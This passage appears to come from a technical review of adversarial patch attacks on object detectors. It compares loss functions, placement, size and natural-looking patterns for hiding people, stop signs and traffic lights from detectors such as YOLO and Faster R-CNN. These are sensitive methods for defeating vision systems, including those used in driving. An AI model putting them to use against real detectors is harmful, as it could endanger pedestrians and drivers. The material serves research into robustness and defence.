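This was one experiment on one detector, and other researchers did not all choose to lower objectness. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the losses of eight later methods. Four lower objectness, two lower the class score and two lower the product of the two, and some add a measure of overlap. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) defines all three versions and says objectness is appealing because the detector treats a box as empty once its objectness score is below the threshold, whatever the class scores are.

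*AdvART* (2023), an attack with patches that resemble artwork, uses the product to lower both factors. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) does the same, and uses an image generator to restrict the patch to natural-looking pictures. Detectors that match image regions to a text prompt need other losses.

### The highest score or every high score

A detector produces many candidate boxes for a person, so L_obj has to combine their scores into one number. Thys and colleagues use the highest objectness score in the image, much as Eykholt and colleagues had used the highest stop-sign probability.

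Wu and colleagues use a squared hinge loss, which adds up a penalty for every candidate box:

L_obj = E [ Σ over boxes i of max(s_i + 1, 0)² ]

Here s_i is the raw score of box i, before any conversion to a probability. It is positive when the detector detects an object in the box and negative otherwise. Wu and colleagues use the objectness score from the region proposal network for two-stage detectors and the "person" class score for one-stage detectors.

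Suppose four boxes on one person have raw scores of 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −3.0. For a box with raw score s, the gradient of the hinge term is 2(s + 1) if s is above −1 and zero otherwise. The table also gives the scores as probabilities under the standard logistic conversion. The last column shows the gradient if the loss is just the highest raw score.

| Raw score | As a probability | Hinge term | Hinge gradient | Gradient of the maximum |
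|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss pushes down the scores of three boxes at once, and pushes hardest on the highest. One of the three is the box at −0.5. The detector already counts it as empty, but the loss still pushes its score down because a small change in the view could bring it back above zero. The loss does not push on the box at −3.0. Wu and colleagues explain that the patch has a limited "capacity", which would be wasted on lowering scores already far below the threshold.

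With the maximum, the optimiser works only on the box at 2.0, even though all four scores depend on the same patch pixels. Suppose a small change to the patch would lower the top score by 0.01 and raise the next one by 0.03. An optimiser using the maximum would make this change because it lowers the top score. The hinge loss would change by about 6 × (−0.01) + 3 × 0.03 = +0.03, so an optimiser using it would avoid the change. If the optimiser using the maximum keeps making such changes, the score that started at 0.5 eventually becomes the highest, and only then does the optimiser start to lower it.

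Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, note that the highest-scoring box can keep changing during the optimisation, which slows it down. This was a particular problem for them because they were optimising the shape and position of their patches as well as the colours, and each switch to another box could move the patch. Giving every detected box equal weight made the process steadier, but most of those boxes fit the object badly. They therefore weighted each box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the real object, so that the best-fitting boxes counted most.

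The losses also measure different things. Thys and colleagues minimise a probability, and the logistic curve is nearly flat close to 1. At a raw score of 2.0, a small drop in the raw score lowers the probability by about a tenth as much. At 5.0, where the probability is 0.993, it lowers the probability by less than a hundredth as much. The photographs in which the detector is most certain therefore contribute least to the gradient of a batch, even though they are where the patch must lower the score most. The hinge loss has its largest gradients on these photographs.

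Published results do not settle whether the hinge loss works better than the maximum, though it looks clearly better in theory. Huang and colleagues tested both groups' patches on INRIA with YOLOv2, the detector that both patches target. Thys and colleagues' patch, made with the maximum, reduced AP to 5.66, while Wu and colleagues' patch, made with the hinge loss, reduced it to 33.74. A plain grey patch gave 67.75. Cao and colleagues tested the same two methods on eight other datasets, where the average AP was 76.33 for Thys and colleagues' patch, 74.52 for Wu and colleagues' patch and 81.74 for random noise.

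The large gap on INRIA is probably due more to the training images than to the loss, since Thys and colleagues optimised their patch on INRIA and Wu and colleagues used COCO. A fair comparison of the two losses would use the same photographs, patch size and detector.

The 5.66 is also far below the 24.97 that Bagley and colleagues report for Thys and colleagues' patch on the same detector and dataset. Differences in the pasted patch's size or the detector's settings could produce such a gap, so AP figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

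### What later losses changed

Some later losses use an average confidence. Huang and colleagues' algorithm averages the confidence of the boxes that the detector still reports, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* combines the average object confidence with a class term. An average gives every box a share of the gradient, but it can be low even when the attack is failing. If one box scores 0.9 and nine others score 0.1, the average is only 0.18, but the detector still reports the person.

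*DOEPatch* (2023) ignores boxes that score below a set threshold, as the hinge loss does. It replaces any lower score with the threshold and adds up the results. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the sum is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0, and reducing the 0.3 would not change it. With this loss, unlike the squared hinge, lowering the 0.9 slightly has the same effect as lowering the 0.6 by the same amount. The same kinds of loss can also combine scores from several detectors, with the aim of making a patch that transfers to others.

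Cao and colleagues object that losses based only on scores don't account for where the boxes are. A patch may suppress the box around the whole body but leave a smaller one around the head and shoulders. Under the usual rule that a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, this counts as a missed person, yet a car would still brake for the smaller box. For each of the ten boxes with the highest confidence, their loss multiplies the box's objectness, its "person" probability and its IoU with the largest person in the image. It then takes the largest product.

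They tested the parts of this product by optimising patches against YOLOv3. Using IoU alone failed even on a single image. The optimiser reduced the overlap to about 0.6, but the detector's confidence stayed high and it still detected the person. Combining IoU with either score helped, and the full product worked best.

It is less clear that the product of confidence and IoU works for the reason Cao and colleagues give. Suppose the box round the whole body has a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9, for a product of 0.54, while the box round the head and shoulders has a confidence of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.3, for a product of 0.21. The optimiser works on the smaller box only after the whole-body box's product has fallen to 0.21, which at the same IoU means a confidence of 0.23. Until then, it does not directly lower the score of the smaller box, which is the kind of leftover box that worried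 Cao and colleagues.

Cao and colleagues' overall results are mostly better than those of Huang and colleagues' method. They count an image as a success if at least one person in it has no overlapping detection box. For patches optimised and tested on YOLOv2, the success rate rose from 67.18% to 71.28% of images. On a small version of YOLOv3, it fell from 80.09% to 75.34%, even though mean AP (mAP), the usual measure, improved from 10.83 to 3.21 (lower is better for the attack). Cao and colleagues also changed how they prepared the training images, so the new loss may not account for all of these differences.

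In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack three stages of the detector, with one term for each. The first lowers the average confidence of "person" boxes above a threshold. The second lowers those boxes' IoU with the real people, weighted by confidence. The third is meant to disrupt NMS. For each pair of high-scoring boxes, it multiplies both confidence scores by a number that grows with the overlap between the boxes. They report that removing any one term weakened the patch on YOLOv5.

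They say that the non-maximum suppression (NMS) term makes boxes more likely to suppress each other. But NMS always keeps the box with the highest score, so it can never delete every box on a person. Minimising the term also pushes the boxes apart, which would make NMS keep more of them.

The NMS term may help simply because it contains the confidence scores, so that it acts largely as another penalty on high scores. In Yan and colleagues' formula, with an NMS limit of 0.5, reducing the overlap of two boxes from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the term by about 35%, while halving one box's confidence cuts it by 50%.

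*AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, computes its loss over several consecutive video frames. A patch optimised on separate photographs may hide a person in most frames of a video but fail abruptly when the cloth moves slightly, an effect known as adversarial flickering. The loss therefore adds a penalty when the person reappears after a run of frames in which the patch hid them. A count of hidden frames would have no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth success score that approaches 1 as objectness falls below the threshold and 0 as it rises above it.

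A patch's strength depends on how it is trained as well as on the loss formula. Huang and colleagues modified Thys and colleagues' method by changing the schedule for shrinking the optimiser's steps, because the original could cut them sharply when progress stalled for a while. They also made the patch smaller relative to the person during optimisation, which they say favours large-scale patterns that survive resizing. AP on YOLOv2 fell from 5.66 to 3.61, and average AP over seven detectors not used in the optimisation fell from 36.46 to 16.59. They describe these changes as slight adjustments to the training, but their algorithm also uses the average confidence where Thys and colleagues use the maximum, which may have contributed to the lower AP.

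Comparisons between losses are easy to get wrong. Yan and colleagues report an mAP of 6.19 for their patch on YOLOv5 with INRIA, 8.76 for Huang and colleagues' method, and 13.39 for Thys and colleagues' method. Huang and colleagues also report 13.39 for Thys and colleagues' method, but 1.37 for their own. The two papers used different image sizes, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but by Huang and colleagues' own figure, their simpler loss beats the three-part loss.

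## How can a small pattern hide objects it does not cover?

A detector's score for a box also depends on pixels outside the box, so a patch can lower the scores even of candidate boxes that contain little or none of it. A patch on the chest has to do this to hide a person. Some researchers have even hidden objects with a patch in the corner of the picture that touches none of the objects.

### Which pixels affect a score

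The receptive field of a value inside a neural network is the part of the image that can affect that value. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN are convolutional networks, in which a layer typically calculates each value from a 3 by 3 block of values in the previous layer. After one such layer a value depends on 3 by 3 pixels, after two on 5 by 5, and after three on 7 by 7. These networks also shrink the image, so later layers extend the receptive field by more pixels. Neighbouring cells on YOLOv2's final grid are 32 pixels apart, so each 3 by 3 layer at that resolution extends the receptive field by 32 pixels in every direction. Four such layers extend it by 128 pixels, in an image 416 pixels wide.

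Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) write in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that in fast detectors such as YOLO, the receptive fields of the final layer span the whole image. R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, was slower and less accurate, but it ran its network separately on each proposed region, so a patch outside a region could not change that region's score. Newer detectors process the picture once, and their scores can draw on an object's surroundings, which researchers call its context.

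A wide receptive field allows distant pixels to influence a value, but their influence may be weak. If two layers each combine three neighbouring values in a row, the final value depends on five pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by three routes and the outermost pixels by one each. Distant pixels therefore have less influence unless the trained weights compensate.

A simplified example shows how a patch on the chest can affect a box around the head and shoulders. Suppose the head adds 1.5 to the box's raw score and the chest, just below the box, adds 1.0. The total of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.92. A plain square over the chest would remove the 1.0, leaving 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. An optimised patch can also add features that lower the score. If these subtract 3.0, the total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, although the head is still in full view. Real networks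 do more than add up scores for body parts, but they also combine positive and negative weights.

### Maps of the objectness score

Two groups have published maps of YOLOv2's objectness scores, with one point for each location on the detector's grid. Wu and colleagues show these maps for several photographs with and without their patches. The scores are high where the people are, but fall at those locations when each person has a patch.

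Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, found the same effect and added a third map. They optimised a decorated border to undo a patch's effect and placed it around the picture. With the border in place, the scores around the patched people rose again, including in pictures with several people of different sizes.

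The maps measured with and without a patch explain little about how the patch works. The attackers optimised their patches to lower the scores in these maps, so low scores confirm only that the optimisation worked.

The border is more informative because it lies outside the original picture and covers neither the person nor the patch. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, the patch of Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's average precision (AP) from 89.63 to 18.80, and adding the border raised it to 51.96. A local pattern can therefore raise scores at a distance as well as lower them. But part of the recovery may simply come from the patch being smaller, because YOLOv2 takes images of a fixed size and the picture has to shrink to make room for the border.

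### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues tested more directly whether a patch can hide objects it does not touch. They pasted a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, less than 6% of the image, near the top left corner and excluded images where it would have overlapped an object of the class they wanted to hide. They optimised one patch for each of the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC dataset to lower YOLOv2's probability for that class at the objects' locations.

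A corner patch can lower AP without hiding anything, by causing false detections at the patch. Saha and colleagues excluded these detections, and mean AP (mAP) still fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related test with a new patch for each picture, the optimised patches cut mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. A white square left it at 76.33 and random noise at 76.20, so the drop came from the pattern rather than from having something in the corner.

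The damage varied widely between classes. AP fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes but only from 75.41 to 65.20 for people, and it hardly changed for dining tables. A patch on the body appears to hide people much better, since Wu and colleagues and others report far larger drops, though the datasets and settings differ.

To test whether context lets a patch hide objects it does not cover, Saha and colleagues changed how much context the detector could use. In one version of YOLOv2, they narrowed the filters in the later layers to 1 by 1, which stops the receptive field from growing there. They trained a second version on pictures with objects pasted into the wrong scenes, and a third with a penalty when pixels outside a box influenced the box's score.

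| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Trained on misplaced objects | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Later filters narrowed to 1 by 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 |

The corner patch had no effect on the version with the narrowed filters. That version was much less accurate on clean pictures, but low accuracy alone does not protect a detector. Another version, which Saha and colleagues trained on patched pictures, scored 64.01 without a patch and 41.55 with one. The table is therefore good evidence that the corner patch works through the receptive field.

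The experiment is weaker evidence for what Saha and colleagues call "contextual reasoning", if that means knowledge of which objects belong in which scenes. AP fell most for classes that included aeroplanes and trains, which usually appear in typical surroundings. But it also fell by 36 points for cats, which appear in almost any setting. The experiment shows that information from the corner reaches the object's grid cells, but not what that information represents.

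In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) ran a similar comparison on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They faintly altered regions away from the cars and pedestrians they wanted the networks to mislabel. The attack barely affected an older network with a limited receptive field but did much more damage to three newer ones that use wider context, although all four share the same basic feature extractor. The newer networks are also more accurate, so here too the attack exploits context that normally helps.

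### DPatch: the patch as the only object

Liu and colleagues built DPatch after the classifier patch failed in their test. DPatch also works from the corner of the image. A detector's training loss measures how far its output is from a list of the real objects in the image. Liu and colleagues replaced this list with a false one, whose only entry was the position and size of the patch, and adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce the loss. A detector that matched the false list perfectly would report only the patch.

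In the targeted version, the entry also has a class, such as "tv", and the detector should report a television where the patch is. The untargeted version uses the label 0 instead of an object class. Liu and colleagues tested both on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC images. The untargeted patch cut mAP from 75.10 to 2.90, and a targeted "tv" patch cut it to 0.98.

The drop in mAP depended heavily on the target label. mAP fell to 0.38 with "cow" as the target, but only to about 25 with "bike" and 33.50 with "boat". Liu and colleagues found that the loss for the patch's position stayed high for "bike", which means the optimiser failed to find pixels that would make the detector place a box accurately on the patch.

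The paper has inconsistencies that make its exact figures unreliable but do not change the broad result. The text gives an mAP of 0 for the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, but the table gives 2.90. For the same attack on YOLO, the table gives an overall mAP of 0.00, although its figures for the 20 classes average about 3.4. The paper's formula for the untargeted attack increases the loss on the real objects, while its description of the training uses the false label.

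False detections at the patch cannot explain the whole drop. A false "tv" box can lower precision only for the "tv" class, yet in the "tv" test AP fell below 10 for every class. The detector must also have missed or mislabelled the real objects, or scored them below false detections of the same class.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with maps of the regions that each detector selected as likely objects. These regions were spread over the picture when there was no patch, but gathered around the patch when there was one, in both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues conclude that the patch works by taking the place of the real objects, but the maps only show where the selected regions were and don't establish this explanation.

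### Lee and Kolter's objection

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in DPatch. Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches to the valid range of pixel values. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the optimiser could use values such as 5 or −3, which no printer or screen can produce. A patch with such values can have a much larger effect on the network than any real pattern of the same size.

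Lee and Kolter also replaced the false label. They kept the list of real objects and changed the patch to make the detector's ordinary training loss as large as possible:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J))

δ is the patch, J is the loss on the real objects, and ∇J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the patch's pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and α is the step size. Clipping sets any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. For example, with a step of 0.1, increasing a pixel from 0.95 would give 1.05, which clipping reduces to 1.

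They compared the two methods on YOLOv3 with pictures from the COCO dataset, this time clipping both patches. They placed each patch at random positions and varied its rotation, brightness and size, from 80 by 80 to 120 by 120 pixels in a picture of 416 by 416. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, mAP was:

| Patch | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| DPatch, clipped | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 7.2 |

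Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image. Without clipping, DPatch had reached 4.88 at the same threshold, but that test was easier because the patch was always the same size and stayed in the top left corner.

Lee and Kolter's result is strong, but it is not purely a test of influence at a distance. They placed patches at random positions, where they sometimes covered part of an object, and the largest patches filled about 8% of the picture. Saha and colleagues excluded such overlaps and found a much smaller drop in mAP. Lee and Kolter also counted false detections at the patch, which lower mAP even when the detector still finds the real objects.

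Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch is weak because its false label puts the only object in a single grid cell, so the loss comes mainly from the box responsible for that cell. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low, and any remaining detections of real objects add little to it. They add only to the objectness part of the loss, because the false label contains no other objects to compare their class and position with. With Lee and Kolter's method, every cell that contains part of a real object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector finds none of the real objects.

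This explanation fits the results, since the detector often reported the DPatch with high confidence and went on reporting everything else. But DPatch offers it as a suspicion and does not measure how much each cell contributed to the loss. The results on Faster R-CNN need a separate explanation, because a two-stage detector does not assign objects to grid cells in the same way.

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, but its effect weakened with distance. The patch had to be larger at the side of the picture to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those the detector was most confident about.

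Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured this decline with a patch made by the same method. They pasted the patch at many positions in a picture of an indoor scene and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch stopped working when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. That figure comes from one object in one scene, and they note that the limit depends on the patch's size, the resolution and the object.

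*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes an attack on stop signs that uses a separate trigger placed nearby. The attack's success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from the sign, and the effect became negligible beyond 30 centimetres. The paper names two likely causes but does not separate them: the detector's limited receptive field, which would give distant pixels less influence on a score, and too little variation in the trigger's position during optimisation.

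### Lowering other scores or outcompeting them

A patch may hide objects by drawing the detector's response to itself, but this explanation does not fit every detector, because boxes in different places do not always compete.

YOLO's boxes compete very little, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes only boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. A high-scoring box in the corner cannot remove a box on a person across the room, so the person disappears only if the scores of their own boxes fall. Lee and Kolter's patch attracted most of YOLOv3's high-scoring boxes in the example they plotted, but this must have accompanied the suppression of other objects rather than caused it through NMS.

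An attack on traffic lights provides some evidence that a patch can suppress objects without standing out itself. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes printed patches that stopped a detector from reporting a red light when placed under the traffic light. One kind also made the detector report a green light that was not there, and a heat map of the regions that influenced the detector showed a strongly "green" area on this kind of patch. Patches made with an added constraint on the bounding boxes had no such area and produced no false green lights, but they still suppressed the red one. Such heat maps are a rough guide, so the result is not conclusive.

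Proposals compete more in Faster R-CNN, because only a few hundred reach its second stage. A patch that produced enough high-scoring proposals could crowd out those for a real object. But a small patch would have to produce hundreds of boxes that differ enough to survive the removal of near-duplicates. Crowding out alone is therefore unlikely to explain DPatch's results. Liu and colleagues' maps would look much the same whether the patch crowded out the real objects or lowered their scores directly.

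DETR is a detector that passes features from a convolutional network to a transformer, which divides the picture into many small units called tokens. Each token collects information from all the others in amounts set by attention weights. Because these weights add up to one, the tokens compete for attention. Suppose a picture has 625 tokens and all the raw scores behind one token's weights are 0. Each token then receives 1/625 of the attention, or 0.16%. If a patch raises one score to 10, the token with that score receives e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 624), or about 97%, and the other 624 tokens share the remaining 3%.

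In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR in this way. They optimised a patch for each of 100 images, placed it near the top left corner and targeted the token at the patch's centre. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image. On one version of DETR, a patch optimised with the usual loss cut mAP from 54.41 to 31.76. When they added a term that rewarded attention to the targeted token, mAP fell to 2.07. The evaluation excluded boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so false detections there cannot explain the drop.

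Drawing attention was enough on this version. mAP still fell to 2.05 when the usual loss was removed and the patch was no longer optimised directly to change the detector's output. On a smaller version, the same attack lowered mAP only from 53.00 to 29.52. Lovisotto and colleagues also measured the attention weights and found that the patch's token drew a large share. This is the clearest evidence that a patch can draw attention away from the rest of a picture, but it applies to detectors with this kind of attention and is weak evidence about YOLO.

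Other work has looked for unusual features at the patch itself. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier defence that limits the abnormally large feature values that universal patches tend to produce. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers a related idea, patch-feature energy, from Kim, Yu and Ro's *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (2022). This defence uses a trait that different patches share in a network's deeper layers. Such a trait can help a defender locate a patch, but it is not necessarily what hides the object.

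### A patch on the camera lens

An attacker can also avoid touching the target by putting the pattern on the camera. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, printed blurred, coloured ovals on transparent paper and stuck it to the lens. Because light from the scene passes through the ovals, they tint parts of the picture:

new pixel = (1 − a) × original pixel + a × patch colour

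Here a is the opacity of the patch at that point. If the original value is 0.8, the patch colour is 0.2 and the opacity is 0.4, the new value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The patch never touches the object, but it may cover the object in the image, so it doesn't rely on affecting distant parts of the image as a corner patch does.

Zolfi and colleagues optimised the position, size, shape and colour of eight ovals to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. In digital tests, the patch cut AP for stop signs from 95.17 to 52.7. AP for the other classes, measured against YOLOv5's own detections, fell from 100 to 82.69. The patch also lowered AP for stop signs on two detectors it was not made for, from 81.54 to 57.36 on YOLOv2 and from 94.31 to 54.53 on Faster R-CNN.

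For the physical test, they put the printed patch on a webcam and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. They counted an object as missed if its confidence score was below 0.4:

| Patch on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |

Random ovals hid about a fifth of the stop signs, so the optimisation accounts for roughly half of the effect. A plain red sheet hid far more signs but also hid most other objects, so the driver or the car's own checks would be more likely to notice a problem with the camera. The optimised patch was selective, and in most scenes the detector found the stop sign only very late. Filming a screen leaves out the changing light and focus of a real road. The attacker also needs access to the camera itself, for example before the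 manufacturer installs it.

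## How do a patch's position, size and appearance change its effect?

Most attacks on person detectors put the patch on the person, though some put it in the corner of the picture or on the camera lens. An attacker who puts it on the person has to choose where on the body it goes, how large it is and what it looks like. Size has the clearest effect. Patches that look like ordinary pictures are usually weaker than patches whose appearance is unrestricted, but published tests differ on how much weaker.

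### Position on the target

Most attackers, including Thys and colleagues, fix the patch at the centre of the person's bounding box and optimise only its colours. When Thys and colleagues filmed a printed patch, holding it in the right place seemed quite important, which fits the failures in their digital tests when the patch was off-centre.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, found that their patch worked less well when they shifted it at random. In its usual place, it cut the AP of YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4, to 8.67. With random shifts, AP rose to 30.15. A patch that they also shifted during optimisation did no better, with an AP of 31.63. They suspect that restricting their patches to natural-looking images left too little freedom to find a pattern that tolerates such changes, in which case an unrestricted patch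 might cope better.

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions* (2022) points out that a pattern optimised at one position often works best nearby, which limits how far an attacker can move it afterwards. One alternative is to look for the best location in each image separately, as *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) did for classifiers.

In *Object Hider*, Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) tried two ways of choosing where to place patches. Their task, set by a competition run by Alibaba, was to hide every object in an image from YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN while changing few pixels. They finished in the top 7 of 1,701 teams.

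The first method uses a heatmap to place patches on the regions that most support the detections. For each detected box, it multiplies each feature inside the network by the gradient of the box's confidence with respect to that feature. A region scores highly if it contains strong features that raise the confidence. The method then puts the maps for all the boxes on a common scale, gives larger boxes more weight so that small ones don't dominate, and adds the maps together to make the final heatmap.

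A heatmap made before the attack can go out of date, because the sensitive regions move as the attack changes the picture. The second method, the consensus algorithm, therefore begins by attacking each detector separately. These trial attacks may alter any pixel but are penalized for the total change. The algorithm keeps the small squares that each attack altered most and treats them as votes. It also includes votes from an attack on a third detector, EfficientDet. The squares with the highest totals become the patches, and the final attack changes only the pixels inside them.

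For each image and detector, the competition multiplied the share of boxes removed by (2 − changed pixels / 5,000). Removing every box by changing 1,000 pixels would earn 1.8 points, and removing half of them would earn 0.9. Zhao and colleagues report these totals:

| Patches | Heatmap | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Grids of thin lines | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Grids in several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

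The consensus algorithm beat the heatmap by only 8% with basic patches, while switching to grids raised its score by 59%. A grid can spread over more of an object with the same number of changed pixels. But some of the gain may come from having more attempts at each image rather than from the grid shape, since the team combined the results of several grids.

*RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) removes pixels during the attack. It first alters everything inside the detected boxes until neither YOLOv4 nor Faster R-CNN finds an object, adding up the gradients as it goes. It then divides the boxes into cells, picks the five with the largest total gradient and starts again with a thin grid in each. If the detectors still find something, it periodically adds another patch where the current gradient is largest. Once the number of detections has settled at its minimum, it deletes pixels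 that have changed by less than a third of the average and continues to optimise the rest. Finally, it removes pixels that don't affect the result.

On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, this method hid every object from both detectors. It changed 0.45% of the pixels before the last pass and 0.32% after it. In a 500 by 375 pixel image, 0.32% is 600 pixels, about as many as in a 24 by 24 square. The method computes a new pattern for every picture and changes the pixels digitally, so the pattern doesn't have to work despite a change of view or camera blur. The result therefore doesn't show that a sticker of that size could hide a person.

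The comparison of starting locations in *RPAttack* is more useful for judging where to put a patch, although it covers only pictures of sheep. With at most ten connected regions, and before any removal of pixels, the attack eliminated these shares of the detections:

| Location | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.4% | 60.4% |
| Centre of the box | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| Chosen by gradient | 98.9% | 95.0% |

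The centre is a good default location against YOLOv4, but choosing locations by gradient works better against Faster R-CNN. Without the limit on the number of regions, the centre lost its advantage. Random locations then removed 87.7% of Faster R-CNN's detections, compared with 72.9% for central ones, perhaps because scattered pixels reach more parts of the object.

Removing pixels may not beat Object Hider by much. Huang, Wang and colleagues report an average competition score of 3.149 per image for removing pixels under the ten-region limit, against 2.760 for Object Hider. But Zhao and colleagues report a best total of 3,071 for Object Hider, which would be about 3.07 per image if it covers the same 1,000 images.

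A person wearing a printed shirt cannot move the print for each video frame, so searching for the best patch position in each image mainly shows which parts of the image matter to a detector. The newer *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also searches for positions, using only the detector's scores.

### Size relative to the person

People appear at different sizes in a picture, so researchers usually scale the patch with the person's box. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, use the diagonal of the box:

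side of patch = c × diagonal of box

Their baseline is c = 0.2, which they take from Thys and colleagues. Liang and colleagues use the shorter side of the box instead, and a scale of 0.5:

side of patch = a × shorter side of box

The scale numbers c and a are not directly comparable. For a box 170 cm tall and 50 cm wide, the diagonal is about 177 cm, so c = 0.2 gives a patch about 35 cm across that covers 15% of the box. The larger scale number, a = 0.5, gives a patch 25 cm across that covers 7%, about half as much.

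Hu and colleagues varied the size of a patch on the INRIA pedestrian photographs and measured the AP of YOLOv4-tiny:

| Patch scale | AP |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.04 |
| 0.10 | 74.60 |
| 0.15 | 36.82 |
| 0.20 | 17.27 |
| 0.25 | 5.92 |
| 0.30 | 1.64 |

Most of the drop comes between 0.10 and 0.20. Doubling a patch's side quadruples its area, so the patch covers more of the body and keeps more detail when shrunk to fit the image. If the scale refers to the diagonal here too, a patch at 0.30 would be 53 cm across on the example person, slightly wider than the box.

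They also split the people by how much of the picture each one filled, and concluded that larger people are harder to hide. At a scale of 0.30, AP was 13.50 for people who filled more than a fifth of the picture and 1.41 for the rest. AP was also higher for the larger people at every other scale except 0.10, where it was 55.17 for them and 75.48 for the rest. The figures for the whole dataset are close to those for the smaller people, so the larger group probably contains few examples and its results may be unreliable.

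Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) found a similar trend in *DAP* on YOLOv3-tiny, with AP falling from 58.98 at their smallest patch size to 6.54 at their largest. However, the paper also reports the figures for the two largest sizes, 15.44 and 6.54, as the results with and without simulated creases, so the drop between those sizes may reflect creases as well as size.

A larger patch covers more of the person, which can prevent detection even if the pattern has no effect. Liang and colleagues try to exclude this effect with the conditional attack success rate (cASR), which counts only images in which the model still finds the person under a grey patch. They tested eleven detectors and vision-language models with patches from 0.25 to 1.0 times the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Success generally rose with size, but not at every step. The models that were easiest to fool at one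 size tended to be the easiest at other sizes too.

The exceptions have at least two possible explanations. Liang and colleagues did not vary the scale during optimisation, so a pattern made for one size may have features of the wrong size when enlarged. The set of images that count can also change, because if the grey patch grows with the adversarial one, the people the model still detects under the grey patch will tend to be the easiest to detect.

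Zhang and colleagues enlarged their patches to 1.5 times the baseline, which cancelled the benefit of one defence on Faster R-CNN. They kept the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels, so the larger patches had no more colour values to optimise. They note that a person holding such a large board would look odd, and that patterned clothes can cover as much of the body more naturally. In a digital test without a defence, their optimised clothing pattern reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.03, compared with 88.52 for a random pattern on the same clothes.

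### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

An optimiser that can choose any colours tends to produce a garish pattern that people notice. Hu and colleagues avoided this by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and the other network is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, the generator turns most latent vectors into fairly realistic pictures.

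Hu and colleagues froze the generator and the detector and optimised only the latent vector, passing the gradient back to it through the patch and the generator. The rest of the procedure was the usual one. For BigGAN, one of their generators, this vector has 120 numbers, while the 128 by 128 pixel patch it produces has 49,152 colour values, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. A separate setting fixes the subject of the picture, usually a dog.

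Even so, an unusual latent vector can produce an unnatural picture. To limit this, they clipped each number in the vector:

zᵢ ← min(max(zᵢ, −τ), τ)

During training, the generator received numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of them between −3 and 3. A small τ keeps the latent vector close to this range, while a large τ lets the attack search a wider range of values. The default, τ = 50, is a very loose limit. When ten people ranked five patches with different largest latent values by how natural they looked, the less natural patches were generally stronger.

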